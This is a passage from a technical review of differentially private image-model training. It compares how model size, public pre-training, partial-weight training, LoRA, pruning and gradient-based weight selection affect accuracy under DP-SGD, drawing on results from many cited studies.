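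Private accuracy rose with size in both families, even though the noise vector is about 2.7 times as long in ViT-Huge as in ViT-Base. Mehta and colleagues also conclude that the gap shrinks with size. This is true when the gap is measured against the best baseline, but against the same-batch baseline it rises slightly from ViT-Base to ViT-Large and grows from 2.5 points in the smaller ResNet to 4.1 in the larger.

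Both baselines are reasonable, but they measure different losses. Nobody would choose million-image batches and a dozen updates without privacy, so the accuracy lost to that schedule is part of the accuracy lost to privacy. Only a comparison with the best baseline includes it. The same-batch baseline uses the same schedule, so comparing with it isolates the effect of clipping and noise. The schedule accounts for 11.7 of the 13.7 points lost by ViT-Base and 6.7 of the 8.1 lost by ViT-Huge. The larger ViTs lose less to privacy mainly because they adapt better in a few large steps, and only slightly because they tolerate noise better.

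The same-batch baseline can also be misleading when it trains poorly. ResNet-50x4 reached 49.2% with privacy and 46.1% without when only the final layer was trained, using momentum SGD instead of LAMB. This negative gap reflects a poor optimiser for such large batches, not a benefit of noise. The ResNet trailed ViT-Base in private accuracy by 16.1 points with momentum SGD and by 1.8 points with LAMB.

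Pre-training length also differed between sizes, with 7 passes over JFT-300M for ViT-Base and 14 for ViT-Large and ViT-Huge, so comparing Base with Large doesn't separate the effect of size from that of longer pre-training. Comparing Large with Huge better isolates size, though Huge also uses slightly smaller image patches. Moving from Large to Huge raised private accuracy by 2.7 points and narrowed the gap on both baselines.

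De and colleagues gave NF-ResNets of several depths the same pre-training, 10 passes over JFT-300M, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet at ε = 8, with a separate learning rate for each model. Accuracy rose consistently with depth, whether they fine-tuned all layers or only the last. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, accuracy rose from 75.4% for the 50-layer model to 79.9% for the 200-layer model.

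Much larger batches then raised the NF-ResNet-200's accuracy to 81.3%. Their best network, the NFNet-F3, reached 86.7%, but its 5.4-point lead reflects more than model size. They had pre-trained it on JFT-4B, and the NF-ResNet-200 also improved, to 82.2%, when pre-trained on that dataset. The remaining 4.5 points combine the effects of a different architecture and a second pass over JFT-4B.

The same NFNet-F3 reached 88.5% when fine-tuned without privacy. The gap between its private and non-private accuracy grows as the privacy budget tightens, from 1.8 points at ε = 8 to 4.1 at ε = 1, 4.7 at ε = 0.5 (where private accuracy is 83.8%) and 10.9 at ε = 0.1. The non-private run used dropout and other regularisation that the private runs left out, so these gaps reflect differences in the training recipe as well as privacy. De and colleagues report no matching non-private run for the NF-ResNet-200,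 so their ImageNet results show how private accuracy changes with model size, but not how the gap changes.

DP-SGD trained only the final layer in those best runs, so the number of noisy weights depended on how many features the network outputs, not on its depth. The results show that larger networks give a private classifier better features, but not that adding noise to more weights is harmless.

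### Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10

*Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Mao and Xu, 2022) provides better evidence on the gap. Its main contribution is a way to clip gradients using less memory. DP-SGD requires the length of each image's gradient, and storing every gradient takes a lot of memory. In layers where it saves memory, the paper's software calculates the length directly from the layer's inputs and the errors passed back to it. The software then weights each image's loss so that a second backward pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients. The result is mathematically the same as ordinary clipping, but the method allowed Bu, Mao and Xu to train a 303-million-weight ViT on a single 16 GB graphics processor.

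Bu and colleagues fine-tuned five families of ViT on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, with one pass through the data in batches of 1,000. They updated every layer except a few components their software did not support. Each table cell gives the private accuracy, followed by the gap in percentage points.

| Family | Tiny (5.5–7 million weights) | Small (22–27 million) | Base (86–104 million) | Large (303 million) |
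|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 87.6%, gap 7.6 | 92.8%, gap 4.9 | 94.4%, gap 3.0 | – |
| DeiT | 84.2%, gap 9.2 | 91.2%, gap 5.2 | 94.6%, gap 2.6 | – |
| ConViT | 86.6%, gap 8.0 | 93.2%, gap 3.9 | 94.8%, gap 2.1 | – |
| CrossViT | 88.3%, gap 4.8 | 94.1%, gap 2.1 | 95.2%, gap 2.2 | – |
| BEiT | – | – | 91.7%, gap 5.5 | 93.9%, gap 3.9 |

Private accuracy rises with size in every family. The gap shrinks with each increase in size except the last one for CrossViT, where it stays the same. This is nearly the opposite of what Kurakin and colleagues found for ResNets trained from scratch.

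The accuracy gap shrinks partly because larger models make fewer errors even without privacy. The tiny ViT misclassifies 4.8% of test images without privacy and 12.4% with it, which is 2.6 times as many. The base ViT misclassifies 2.6% and 5.6%, or 2.2 times as many. The gap in percentage points therefore fell by 60% between the two sizes, but the ratio of errors with privacy to errors without it fell by only about 16%. For CrossViT, this ratio was slightly higher at the base size than at the tiny size. For ConViT, it fell further, from 2.4 to 1.6. A narrower gap in percentage points on an easy task such as CIFAR-10 is thus weaker evidence of tolerance to privacy than it appears.

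The comparison also covers only 50 updates, and Bu and colleagues do not report variation between runs. BEiT-Large trailed CrossViT-Base in the table but overtook it with more training, reaching 97.1% at the same ε after three passes at half the learning rate, while CrossViT-Base reached 96.1% after five passes.

The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, which has images like those in CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. At ε = 1, BEiT-Large reached 83.0% and CrossViT-Base 71.9%. BEiT-Large has about three times as many weights, but it was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, while CrossViT was pre-trained on the usual version with 1,000. The 11-point gap therefore does not isolate the effect of size.

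### Separating size from pre-training quality

De and colleagues' experiments with Wide-ResNets make the separation easier. They trained the same WRN-40-4 privately on CIFAR-10 from three starting points. They also fine-tuned a WRN-28-10, which is shallower but wider and has about 36 million weights, compared with 9 million in the WRN-40-4. In every case, they updated all layers with DP-SGD.

| Network | Starting weights | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
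|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-4 | Random | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| WRN-40-4 | Pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 89.0% |
| WRN-40-4 | Pre-trained on ImageNet, shrunk to 32 pixels | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| WRN-28-10 | Pre-trained on ImageNet, shrunk to 32 pixels | 94.8% | 96.6% |

At ε = 1, starting from pre-trained instead of random weights raises the same network's accuracy by 37 points, while quadrupling the number of weights adds 1.2 points. Even this small gain from size differs from the result with random starting weights, where WRN-40-4 had no advantage over the smaller WRN-16-4 at the same budget.

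De and colleagues attribute the larger network's lead to its pre-training, in which it reached 62.4% accuracy on the shrunken ImageNet, compared with 57.4% for WRN-40-4. If they are right, the larger network does better because it learns more from the same public images before private training begins. That is still a reason to choose the larger model, but it doesn't show that DP-SGD itself works better with more weights.

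They found that a stronger pre-trained model always did better after private fine-tuning. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2022) found exceptions in *DP-RAFT*, which compared publicly available networks, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. They trained only a new final layer on each network's features. Their CIFAR-100 results follow.

| Pre-trained network | ImageNet accuracy | Private, ε = 0.1 | Private, ε = 1 | Gap at ε = 1 |
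|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 88.6% | 72.4% | 87.3% | 2.8 points |
| ConvNeXt | 87.5% | 68.4% | 83.7% | 2.9 |
| BEiTv2 | 87.5% | 63.3% | 89.8% | 1.8 |
| ViT-Large | 87.1% | 62.2% | 86.2% | 3.5 |

As ε increased from 0.1 to 1, ConvNeXt fell from second to last, while BEiTv2 rose from third to first. On CIFAR-10, BEiTv2 was the best of the four at ε = 0.1, and at ε = 1 it reached 99.0%, the same accuracy as without privacy. The best pre-trained network therefore depends on both the target task and the privacy budget.

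This need not contradict De and colleagues. The four ImageNet accuracies lie within 1.5 points, while those of the two Wide-ResNets differed by 5 points. A large difference in pre-training quality probably predicts private accuracy, but how well the features suit the new classes can easily outweigh a small one.

### Why fine-tuning tolerates more weights

Good features give a pre-trained network a head start, but they don't fully explain why noise on hundreds of millions of weights doesn't ruin it. One reason is that fine-tuning needs few updates. The theory section's lower limit on the ratio of noise to gradient is proportional to √(pT)/(Nε), so reducing the number of updates T offsets an increase in the number of weights p.

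Fine-tuning a pre-trained model can take far fewer updates than training from scratch. De and colleagues' NF-ResNet-50 took about 72,000 updates to learn ImageNet from scratch, while Mehta and colleagues' pre-trained ViT-Huge took about 12. ViT-Huge has about 24 times as many weights, but because it took 6,000 times fewer updates, its limit is still about 16 times lower, even before allowing for its slightly looser ε. Mehta and colleagues also trained a final layer in a single update on the whole dataset and reached 81.7% accuracy for budgets from ε = 4 to ε = 10.

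Fine-tuning does not always use so few updates. De and colleagues fine-tuned WRN-28-10 for 250 updates at ε = 1, compared with 906 for WRN-40-4 trained from scratch. At ε = 8, they trained both for 2,000 updates. A pre-trained network can reach high accuracy quickly, but it may still gain from more training when the privacy budget allows it.

Another possible reason is that fine-tuning gradients lie in few directions, so the effective dimension stays small as p grows. Mehta and colleagues' results are consistent with this. ViT-Huge reached 80.1% when they trained all its layers and 80.0% when they trained only the last. The last layer has about 1.3 million weights, so training the whole network made the noise vector roughly 22 times as long without lowering accuracy.

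However, a simpler explanation could be that the search had almost frozen the pre-trained layers. Training all layers had sometimes done much worse than training only the last one, so Mehta and colleagues let the search reduce the learning rate of the pre-trained layers by a factor of up to 100,000. At a very low rate, those layers barely change and their noise has little effect. Li and colleagues measured the directions of gradients only in language models, and neither Mehta and colleagues nor De and colleagues measured them in image networks of different sizes. The shorter schedule is therefore the better-supported explanation.

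### Fixed settings and the clipping norm

Using the same training settings for every model can make private fine-tuning appear to fail at larger sizes. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, the base ViT, which has 86 million weights, scored below 80% on CIFAR-10 at the default learning rate, although the tiny and small versions had reached 87.6% and 92.8%. Halving the learning rate raised the base model's accuracy to 94.4%, the best of the three.

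The clipping norm C can also distort a comparison, though less obviously. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Helsinki studied this in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), using two ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k: ViT-Tiny (5 million weights) and ViT-Base (85 million). They trained only the final layer and the normalisation layers, at most 1.5% of the weights, and searched jointly over learning rates, batch sizes and clipping norms.

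Their theorem gives the C that brings the noisy clipped gradient closest to the true one. Let G be the sum, before clipping, of all gradients longer than C, N the sum of their directions (as vectors of length 1), and d the number of trained weights. The expected squared error of the sum is

‖C·N − G‖² + σ²C²d,

where the left-hand part comes from clipping and the right-hand part from noise. The error is smallest when

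C* = (N·G) / (‖N‖² + σ²d).

With the gradients held fixed, more noise or more trained weights would lower the best C. But a tight privacy budget or a weak pre-trained network also leaves more images hard to classify, and their gradients stay long. This increases N·G and can raise the best C.

On SUN397, a set of about 87,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene, the best clipping norm C was larger at small ε than at large ε, and larger for ViT-Tiny than for ViT-Base. A very small C gives every image almost the same influence, so hard images lose the extra influence they would otherwise have. When Rehn and colleagues lowered C from 1 to 0.1 in difficult settings, accuracy rose slightly on the easy classes and fell a lot on the hard ones.

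A comparison that fixes a small C can therefore favour the larger model. Mehta and colleagues used C = 1 at every size and tested other values only on the final layer of their largest ViT. In that test, C = 0.1 made no difference and C = 10 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. If the pattern Rehn and colleagues found holds on ImageNet, the smaller ViTs might have gained from a larger C, which would shrink the measured benefit of size. This is a conjecture, because Rehn and colleagues trained few of the weights and their larger model was also more capable.

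Batch size causes a similar problem, because with a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger batch means fewer updates. Rehn and colleagues tracked the total noise over a run, σ√T, and found that at tight budgets it hardly changes over a wide range of batch sizes. A moderate batch then allows more updates with almost no extra noise, and it can outperform a very large one. On CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny needed at least about 20 updates to do well, regardless of the number of passes.

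In Mehta and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, ViT-Base's lead over ResNet-50x4 in private accuracy depended heavily on batch size. The lead was 12.6 points with batches of 131,000 images but only one point with batches eight times as large.

### Failure at 11 billion parameters

The clearest recent result against larger models comes from vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and produce text. In *Bigger Is Not Better Under Differential Privacy*, presented at a 2026 ICLR conference workshop, Su, Guo and colleagues used DP-SGD to fine-tune PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion, at privacy budgets of ε = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They changed only the noise between budgets, keeping the data, number of passes, batch size, clipping norm and other settings fixed.

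The 3B model trained stably at every privacy budget and stayed close to its non-private performance, but the 11B model failed at all of them. Its loss stayed high and flat, and its word-overlap scores against the reference answers collapsed. Its BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, fell much less. Su and colleagues suggest that BERTScore can reveal some remaining usefulness that word overlap misses, though a lenient measure might also hide a failure.

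The length of the noise vector is an unlikely cause, because a privacy budget a thousand times looser did not help. A large ε does not prove that noise is harmless, since Kurakin and colleagues' ResNets still lost 13 points or more at ε ≈ 10⁷. But their accuracy rose steadily as the budget loosened, while the 11B model's loss stayed flat.

Su and colleagues also trained far fewer than 11 billion parameters. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. DP-SGD adds noise only to the gradients of A and B.

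LoRA has problems of its own under privacy. If training adds errors E and F to the two matrices, the correction becomes

(B + E)(A + F) = BA + BF + EA + EF,

so each error is multiplied by the other matrix, and the two errors by each other. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* identifies this kind of noise amplification, along with interference between the gradients of the two matrices, as a reason why LoRA loses accuracy in private training spread over many devices. It reports that large vision models suffer most. Interference between gradients could persist at ε = 1,000, when there is much less noise to amplify.

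A poor learning rate or clipping norm for the 11B model would explain the failure at least as well. Bu and colleagues' base ViT did badly until they halved its learning rate, and relaxing ε would not correct a poorly chosen learning rate. Su and colleagues call the 11B model "optimization-limited" and suggest that it may need other measures to stabilise training. Training it with clipping but no noise, at several learning rates, would separate these causes.

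Besides differing in size, the two models come from different companies and have different architectures, and the 11B version had already been tuned to follow instructions. One model from each family cannot show a trend. In language models, *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) reported the reverse pattern within a single family. Larger GPT-2 models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, produced better text when fine-tuned privately and lost less quality to privacy. The 11B result is a good reason not to reuse a smaller model's settings, but it is weak evidence of a limit on size.

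### The dispute over public pre-training data

All these accuracies depend on public images that may resemble the private ones too closely. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini raised this objection in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), arguing that the usual benchmarks do not test whether pre-trained models work in sensitive domains, such as medicine, that public web data may cover poorly. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles, an overlap that Cyffers also criticises.

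The objection directly affects the comparison of sizes. If a network can already recognise the classes, it needs to learn little from the private images, so privacy can't lower its accuracy much. A larger network that has learned more from public data would then show a smaller gap even if DP-SGD handled it no better. Panda and colleagues point out that a strong enough pre-trained model can classify CIFAR-10 images well without any training on them, which amounts to ε = 0. Their 99.0% accuracy with no gap is therefore impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well the model learns from private data.

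Mehta et al. and De et al. both removed duplicates, which protects the privacy guarantee but does not answer this objection, because the remaining public images can still show the same kinds of object. Results on harder or less familiar tasks answer it better. De et al. took an NF-ResNet-50 pre-trained on JFT-300M and fine-tuned it on Places-365, a collection of 1.8 million scene images. It reached 55.1% accuracy at ε = 8 and 57.0% without privacy, a gap of only 1.9 points on a task that was difficult even without privacy.

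In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Leonard Berrada and colleagues (2023) moved further from ordinary photographs by privately fine-tuning pre-trained models on four datasets, two of them medical. Their models came within a few percentage points of the best non-private accuracy. This is good evidence that private fine-tuning can work when the sensitive images look unlike the public ones, but it doesn't show whether larger models keep their advantage in such cases. Testing that would require models of several sizes with the same pre-training, each fine-tuned with and without privacy. Lange and colleagues' X-ray experiments hint slightly that larger models might keep it, since their best model at ε = 0.1 was a pre-trained ResNet-50.

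Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also question whether images scraped from the web should count as public. People who posted a photograph for one purpose may not have agreed to its use in training, and the stated ε gives them no protection. De and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training on sensitive data has its own privacy risks. Pre-training under differential privacy as well would extend the guarantee to those images but reduce accuracy further.

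Their last concern is that pre-training helps most with the largest models, which many users cannot run on their own machines. To benefit from a more accurate private model, a hospital might have to send its images to an outside company, which could lose more privacy than the training guarantee protects. More efficient training weakens this concern for mid-sized models, since Bu and colleagues needed only one graphics processor for BEiT-Large, but the concern remains serious for models too large to train locally.

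## Experiments that train only part of a network

A larger network has more weights that receive noise, but it may also learn more slowly or start from different features. Comparing networks of different sizes mixes these effects. An experimenter can isolate the effect of noise by keeping the same network and varying how many of its weights DP-SGD trains. If accuracy falls because too many weights receive noise, training fewer weights should restore it.

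Experiments can leave a weight out of training by freezing or pruning it. A frozen weight keeps its starting value and still helps compute the output, so it adds capacity without adding noise. A pruned weight is set to zero and adds neither capacity nor noise. Both methods shorten the noise vector, whose length is proportional to the square root of the number of trained weights.

To test whether the untrained part of a large network is useful, an experiment also needs a smaller dense network (one that uses and trains all its weights) with as many weights as DP-SGD trains in the large one. The extra size helps if the large network is more accurate, and is harmless if the two are equally accurate. None of the last-layer, bias, pruning or freezing experiments below includes this comparison.

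### The last layer against the whole network

De and colleagues fine-tuned their pre-trained WRN-28-10 both by training only the final layer and by training all layers. The final layer takes 640 features as input, so it has 6,410 trained parameters for ten classes and 64,100 for a hundred.

| Dataset | Trained weights | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6,410 (last layer) | 93.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
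| CIFAR-10 | 36 million (all) | 94.8% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64,100 (last layer) | 70.3% | 73.9% | 76.1% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36 million (all) | 67.4% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 81.8% |

Full training was more accurate than training only part of the network in every case except CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, where it was 2.9 points less accurate. With equal noise settings, training all layers makes the noise vector about 75 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 24 times as long on CIFAR-100. The length of the noise vector alone doesn't explain these results, because full training was more accurate at every privacy budget on CIFAR-10, where the length increased most.

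Noise still seems to affect accuracy. On both datasets, the advantage of full training shrinks as the privacy budget gets smaller, and on CIFAR-100 it disappears between ε = 2 and ε = 1. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so there is less signal relative to the noise. Adding noise to more weights therefore lowers accuracy, but better features can outweigh this effect.

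De and colleagues ran the same comparison on the scene dataset Places-365, with and without privacy. Training only the last layer of an NF-ResNet-50 (about 0.75 million weights) gave 54.4% accuracy at ε = 8 and 54.5% without privacy, a gap of 0.1 points. Training all of the roughly 24 million weights gave the 55.1% private accuracy reported earlier, 1.9 points below the non-private result. Full training lost far more accuracy to privacy but was still 0.7 points more accurate than last-layer training at ε = 8. That advantage may be understated, because they tried three noise levels for the last layer and only one for the whole network.

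ImageNet is the main exception at a loose budget. At ε = 8, training only the last layer of an NF-ResNet (about 2 million weights) was consistently slightly better than training the whole network (about 26 million weights in the 50-layer version). These runs used batches of 1,024 and σ = 0.6, so the noise on each weight's averaged gradient was about 17 times as large as in the same team's later runs, which used batches of 262,144 and σ = 9.1. The later runs trained only the last layer, partly so that each image's features could be computed once and stored. Full training was therefore not tested at the lower noise level. In Mehta and colleagues' large-batch runs, the two methods tied on ViT-Huge.

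### Training only the biases

A bias is a constant that a layer adds to each of its outputs. Biases make up about a thousandth of the weights in a ViT, but they occur throughout the network, so training them can adjust every layer. In *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained only the biases and a new final layer, mainly to save time and memory. Computing the gradient of an ordinary weight requires storing the layer's input, while the gradient of a bias depends only on the error passed back from the output.

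They fine-tuned a ViT-Large on CIFAR-100 for three passes, with these results:

| What DP-SGD trains | Trained weights | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.1 million | 86.2% | 87.3% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Biases and last layer | 0.38 million | 90.2% | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| All weights | 303 million | 87.7% | 90.1% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

Freezing all but 0.38 million weights raised accuracy by 2.5 points at ε = 1 and by 1.0 at ε = 8. Of the fine-tuning results, this one most clearly supports the idea that noise on many weights does harm, since freezing helps most at the tightest budget. However, the harm is modest given that training every weight makes the noise vector about 28 times as long.

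The table also shows that which weights DP-SGD trains matters more here than how many. Training only the last layer adds the least noise but gives the lowest accuracy at every privacy budget, lower even than full training, which adds noise to 3,000 times as many weights. In another test at ε = 1, Bu and colleagues trained the biases but left the new final layer at its random starting values, and accuracy fell to 14.0%.

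Some of the advantage of bias training may be unrelated to noise. The runs made only 150 updates, in three passes with batches of 1,000, and the bias runs used a learning rate ten times that of the full runs. Matching runs without privacy would show how much of the difference remains when no noise is added.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of which parameters to train hardly mattered for this network. At ε = 1, bias training and full training both reached 98.9% accuracy, and last-layer training reached 98.4%. At ε = 2, CrossViT-Base reached 96.1% with full training and 95.7% with bias training, and ViT-Base reached 97.4% with full training and 97.7% with bias training.

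Full training was clearly more accurate than partial training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with attributes such as smiling. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 at ε = 8. Accuracy on smiling was 66.2% when they trained only the last layer (about a thousand weights), 88.2% when they also trained the biases (about 5,000 more), and 91.0% when they trained all 11 million or so weights. The network had learned its features from ImageNet, which has no labels for facial attributes, so the frozen features were probably a poor fit.

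The ResNet-18 had no biases in its convolutional layers. Adding them raised accuracy from 86.9% to 87.3% on the task of predicting many attributes of faces, and training the whole network raised it to 88.4%. Accuracy on this task rose each time more weights were trained with noise, because training only a few weights could not change the network enough.

The CIFAR-100 results at ε = 1 come closest to a comparison with a smaller dense network. Training all 86 million weights of ViT-Base gave 83.9% accuracy, while training only 0.38 million weights of ViT-Large gave 90.2%, so the larger network's frozen weights were useful. But ViT-Large also beat ViT-Base by 3.8 points when DP-SGD trained all the weights of both, so most of the 6.3-point lead comes from the larger network and the rest from freezing.

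### Low-rank updates and gradient projection

*Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes reparametrised gradient perturbation, which reduces the number of noisy values in each update but, unlike freezing, lets every weight in a layer change. Each update to a weight matrix W has four steps.

1. Generate two thin matrices, L and R, called gradient carriers.
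2. Run the network in a form that includes L and R, and compute each image's gradients for them.
3. Clip these gradients and add noise.
4. Combine the noisy results into an approximate gradient for W, and update W.

If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the carriers have rank 16, DP-SGD adds noise to 32,000 numbers instead of a million, which reduces the length of the noise vector by a factor of 5.6. New carriers at each update let W move in different directions during training, whereas LoRA leaves W frozen.

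Tests on language models by Bu and colleagues suggest that adding noise in fewer directions does not guarantee higher accuracy. On four text tasks with two sizes of RoBERTa, all at ε = 8, Yu and colleagues' method scored 0.5 to 3.1 points below full private training in all eight cases. LoRA and adapters (small trainable layers inserted between frozen ones) gave mixed results. With the larger RoBERTa, LoRA trained about 3.3 million of 355 million weights and scored 95.3% on sentiment classification, compared with 93.8% for full training, but it scored 0.3 points lower than full training on a question-answering task. These results may not carry over to image networks, for which few tests compare low-rank updates with full private training.

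Gradient projection, a related approach, uses public data to estimate a few directions that contain most of the gradient, then projects the private gradients onto them before adding noise. Adamczewski, He and Park (2023) report in *Pre-Pruning and Gradient-Dropping Improve Differentially Private Image Classification* that one of Yu and colleagues' methods, which used public data, raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-20 from 37% to 60% at ε = 2.

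That is a large gain for a network with only about 270,000 weights, but accuracy started low and the public data may have helped in other ways. De and colleagues' WRN-16-4, with ten times as many weights, reached 64.9% at the same ε without projection or public data. Gradient embedding perturbation, another 2021 method from Yu's group, reached 94.8% at ε = 2 with a pre-trained ResNet-152. However, Bu and colleagues list this as a last-layer result, so it does not test projection across a large network.

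### Pruning before private training

Adamczewski and colleagues tested both pruning before training and gradient dropping, which updates a different subset of weights at each step. They compared three ways to choose the weights to prune. Random pruning and SynFlow, which scores connections by how much signal they can carry, do not use the training images, so they consume none of the privacy budget. SNIP consumes some of it because it needs the private images to estimate how much removing each connection would change the loss. SynFlow did best at high pruning rates.

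A WRN-16-4 was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 using De and colleagues' method. At ε = 1, the full network with 2.7 million weights reached 56.8% accuracy, the best pruned network 57.4%, and the best combination of pruning and dropping 57.5%. The gain from the combination fell to 0.3 points at ε = 4. On ImageNet at ε = 1, the combination raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 6.1% to 6.8%.

These gains are far smaller than the reduction in noise would suggest. Pruning 90% of the weights makes the noise vector about 3.2 times shorter. By the accountant's rule, loosening ε from 1 to 3 reduces the noise by roughly the same factor, and that change raised the accuracy of De and colleagues' WRN-16-4 by 12 points. In the detailed results of Adamczewski and colleagues, pruning 90% of the weights raised accuracy only from 56.0% to 57.1%.

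It is uncertain whether pruning improves accuracy. The accuracies for 100 combinations of pruning and dropping rates all lay between 55.7% and 57.5%, with no steady trend. Picking the best of so many noisy results would produce an apparent gain even if pruning had no effect. The unpruned network's accuracy is 56.0% in one table and 56.8% in another.

The quadratic model from the theory section helps to explain why leaving out random weights makes so little difference. Suppose the trained weights account for a share a of the gradient's squared length and a share h of the total curvature. If the remaining gradients are still longer than C, clipping gives them the same length as before. A step of size η then lowers the loss by about η√a·P through the gradient and raises it by η²h·Q through the noise, where P and Q are the same for every subset. With the best η, the net improvement is

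(a/h) · P² / (4Q).

A random 10% of the weights has about 10% of the squared gradient and 10% of the curvature, so a/h stays at 1 and nothing changes. Training fewer weights helps only if they account for more of the gradient than of the curvature. (The calculation ignores the curvature along the gradient itself, and it requires a larger learning rate for a smaller subset.)

Results with a pre-trained network were worse for gradient dropping. Adamczewski and colleagues fine-tuned a WRN-28-10 at ε = 1, either pruning it with SynFlow or dropping random gradient updates.

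| Weights updated per step | CIFAR-10, pruned | CIFAR-10, dropped | CIFAR-100, pruned | CIFAR-100, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million (all) | 94.65% | 94.65% | 67.40% | 67.40% |
| 29 million | 94.75% | 94.69% | 67.64% | 65.85% |
| 22 million | 94.60% | 94.30% | 67.15% | 62.84% |
| 15 million | 94.69% | 94.05% | 67.03% | 58.08% |
| 7 million | 94.35% | 92.81% | 66.48% | 47.56% |

Dropping 80% of the updates lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost 20 points, although it also cut the length of the noise vector in each step by more than half. The method drops the same share of updates in every layer, including the new final layer, whose weights start out random and need many updates. De and colleagues trained only the final layer of the same type of network, which has 64,100 weights, and reached 70.3% accuracy. A learning rate too low for the sparser updates could also have reduced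 accuracy.

Pruning did little harm in the same test, but the paper describes the pruned weights both as removed and as merely excluded from updates. It is therefore unclear whether 80% of the pre-trained network's weights were absent or still supplying features.

### Choosing weights from private gradients

Huiqi Zhang and Fang Xie's June 2026 method, TP-TopK, looks for the useful weights with private data alone. In *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, they first train the whole network with DP-SGD for T₁ steps and give each weight j the score

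(1/T₁) · Σ g̃ₜⱼ² − (σC/B)²,

where g̃ₜⱼ is its noisy averaged gradient at step t. The subtracted term is the part of the square that noise alone would produce. They then freeze the weights with low scores and train the rest. The scores cost no extra privacy because they use only gradients that already contain noise, but the first phase uses up some of the budget.

By their criterion, freezing weights reduces the total error of a single update if the squared length of the discarded gradient is smaller than the squared length of the noise that would have been added to those weights. In their measurements without noise, 10% of the weights accounted for 86.4% of the squared length of the gradient. This is some evidence that gradients are concentrated even in image networks trained from scratch, but it does not establish that the number of important directions stays fixed as networks grow.

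Their CIFAR-10 results are averages over three seeds. In the ε = 3 runs, the second phase trained 40% of the weights.

| Weights trained in the second phase | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary DP-SGD) | 55.20% | 60.80% | 68.45% |
| Random subset | 63.18% | 69.67% | 72.33% |
| Subset with the highest scores | 64.41% | 71.05% | 72.82% |

The scored subset beat a random one of the same size by 0.5 to 1.4 points, which is good evidence that the choice of weights matters. Both subsets beat ordinary DP-SGD by much more, but that gain is harder to attribute to less noise. In a single-seed test at ε = 8, freezing a random 20% of the weights gave 72.44% accuracy, about 4 points above ordinary DP-SGD, though it shortened the noise vector by only 11%. Freezing a random 80% shortened the vector by 55% but gave a lower accuracy of 71.87%. If the shorter noise vector caused the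 gain, freezing more weights should have increased it.

Something else in the training procedure probably accounts for much of the difference. A run with the same two phases but every weight active in both would test this. The paper also contains reporting errors. Zhang and Xie give identical accuracies for their own random-subset runs and an earlier method on three datasets at three privacy budgets, though the earlier method's figures supposedly come from another paper. Their stated gains on Fashion-MNIST also disagree with their table.

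They obtained a more practical result on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs used to screen for diabetic eye disease. At ε = 8, ordinary DP-SGD detected 4% of the diseased cases, training a random subset detected 46%, and training the scored subset detected 52%. Training without privacy detected 61%. Part of this difference comes from the fixed decision threshold. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks diseased above healthy cases across all thresholds, varied less. It was 61.4 for ordinary DP-SGD, 68.2 for the scored subset and 71.3 without privacy.

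An appendix to *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) includes a simpler freezing test. Xu and Chen trained LeNet on MNIST for ten rounds at ε = 1 and froze the 77% of weights with the smallest values during the first three rounds. Accuracy was 95.11% without freezing and 96.71% with it. If this was the standard LeNet-5, about 14,000 of its 62,000 weights were trained during those three rounds. The gain is larger than in the CIFAR-10 pruning tests, but it comes from one small network at one privacy budget.

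A smaller dense network would be an easy comparison to add to these experiments. A WRN-16-4 with 90% of its weights pruned has about 270,000 left, and a 16-layer network about a third as wide would have roughly the same number. Tramèr and Boneh gained 1.5 points at ε = 3 just by building a smaller convolutional network, which is more than the pruning experiments gained on CIFAR-10. There is little reason yet to think that a large pruned network does better than a small dense one.

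## Private pre-training and scaling laws

Freezing and pruning reduce the number of weights that receive noise. Another option is to train every weight on far more private data, so that each update needs less noise for the same privacy budget. Two groups have pre-trained vision models this way on hundreds of millions of web images, which extends the privacy guarantee to images that fine-tuning studies treat as public. Their larger models were more accurate, but they trained non-private versions at only one size. The most complete study of how model size, data, compute and privacy interact is on language models.

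### ViP

Few labelled datasets have hundreds of millions of images, so private pre-training at this scale needs a task without class labels. Contrastive learning, a common choice, trains a network to tell each image apart from the others in its batch. Each image's loss then depends on the whole batch, which breaks DP-SGD's guarantee just as batch normalisation does.

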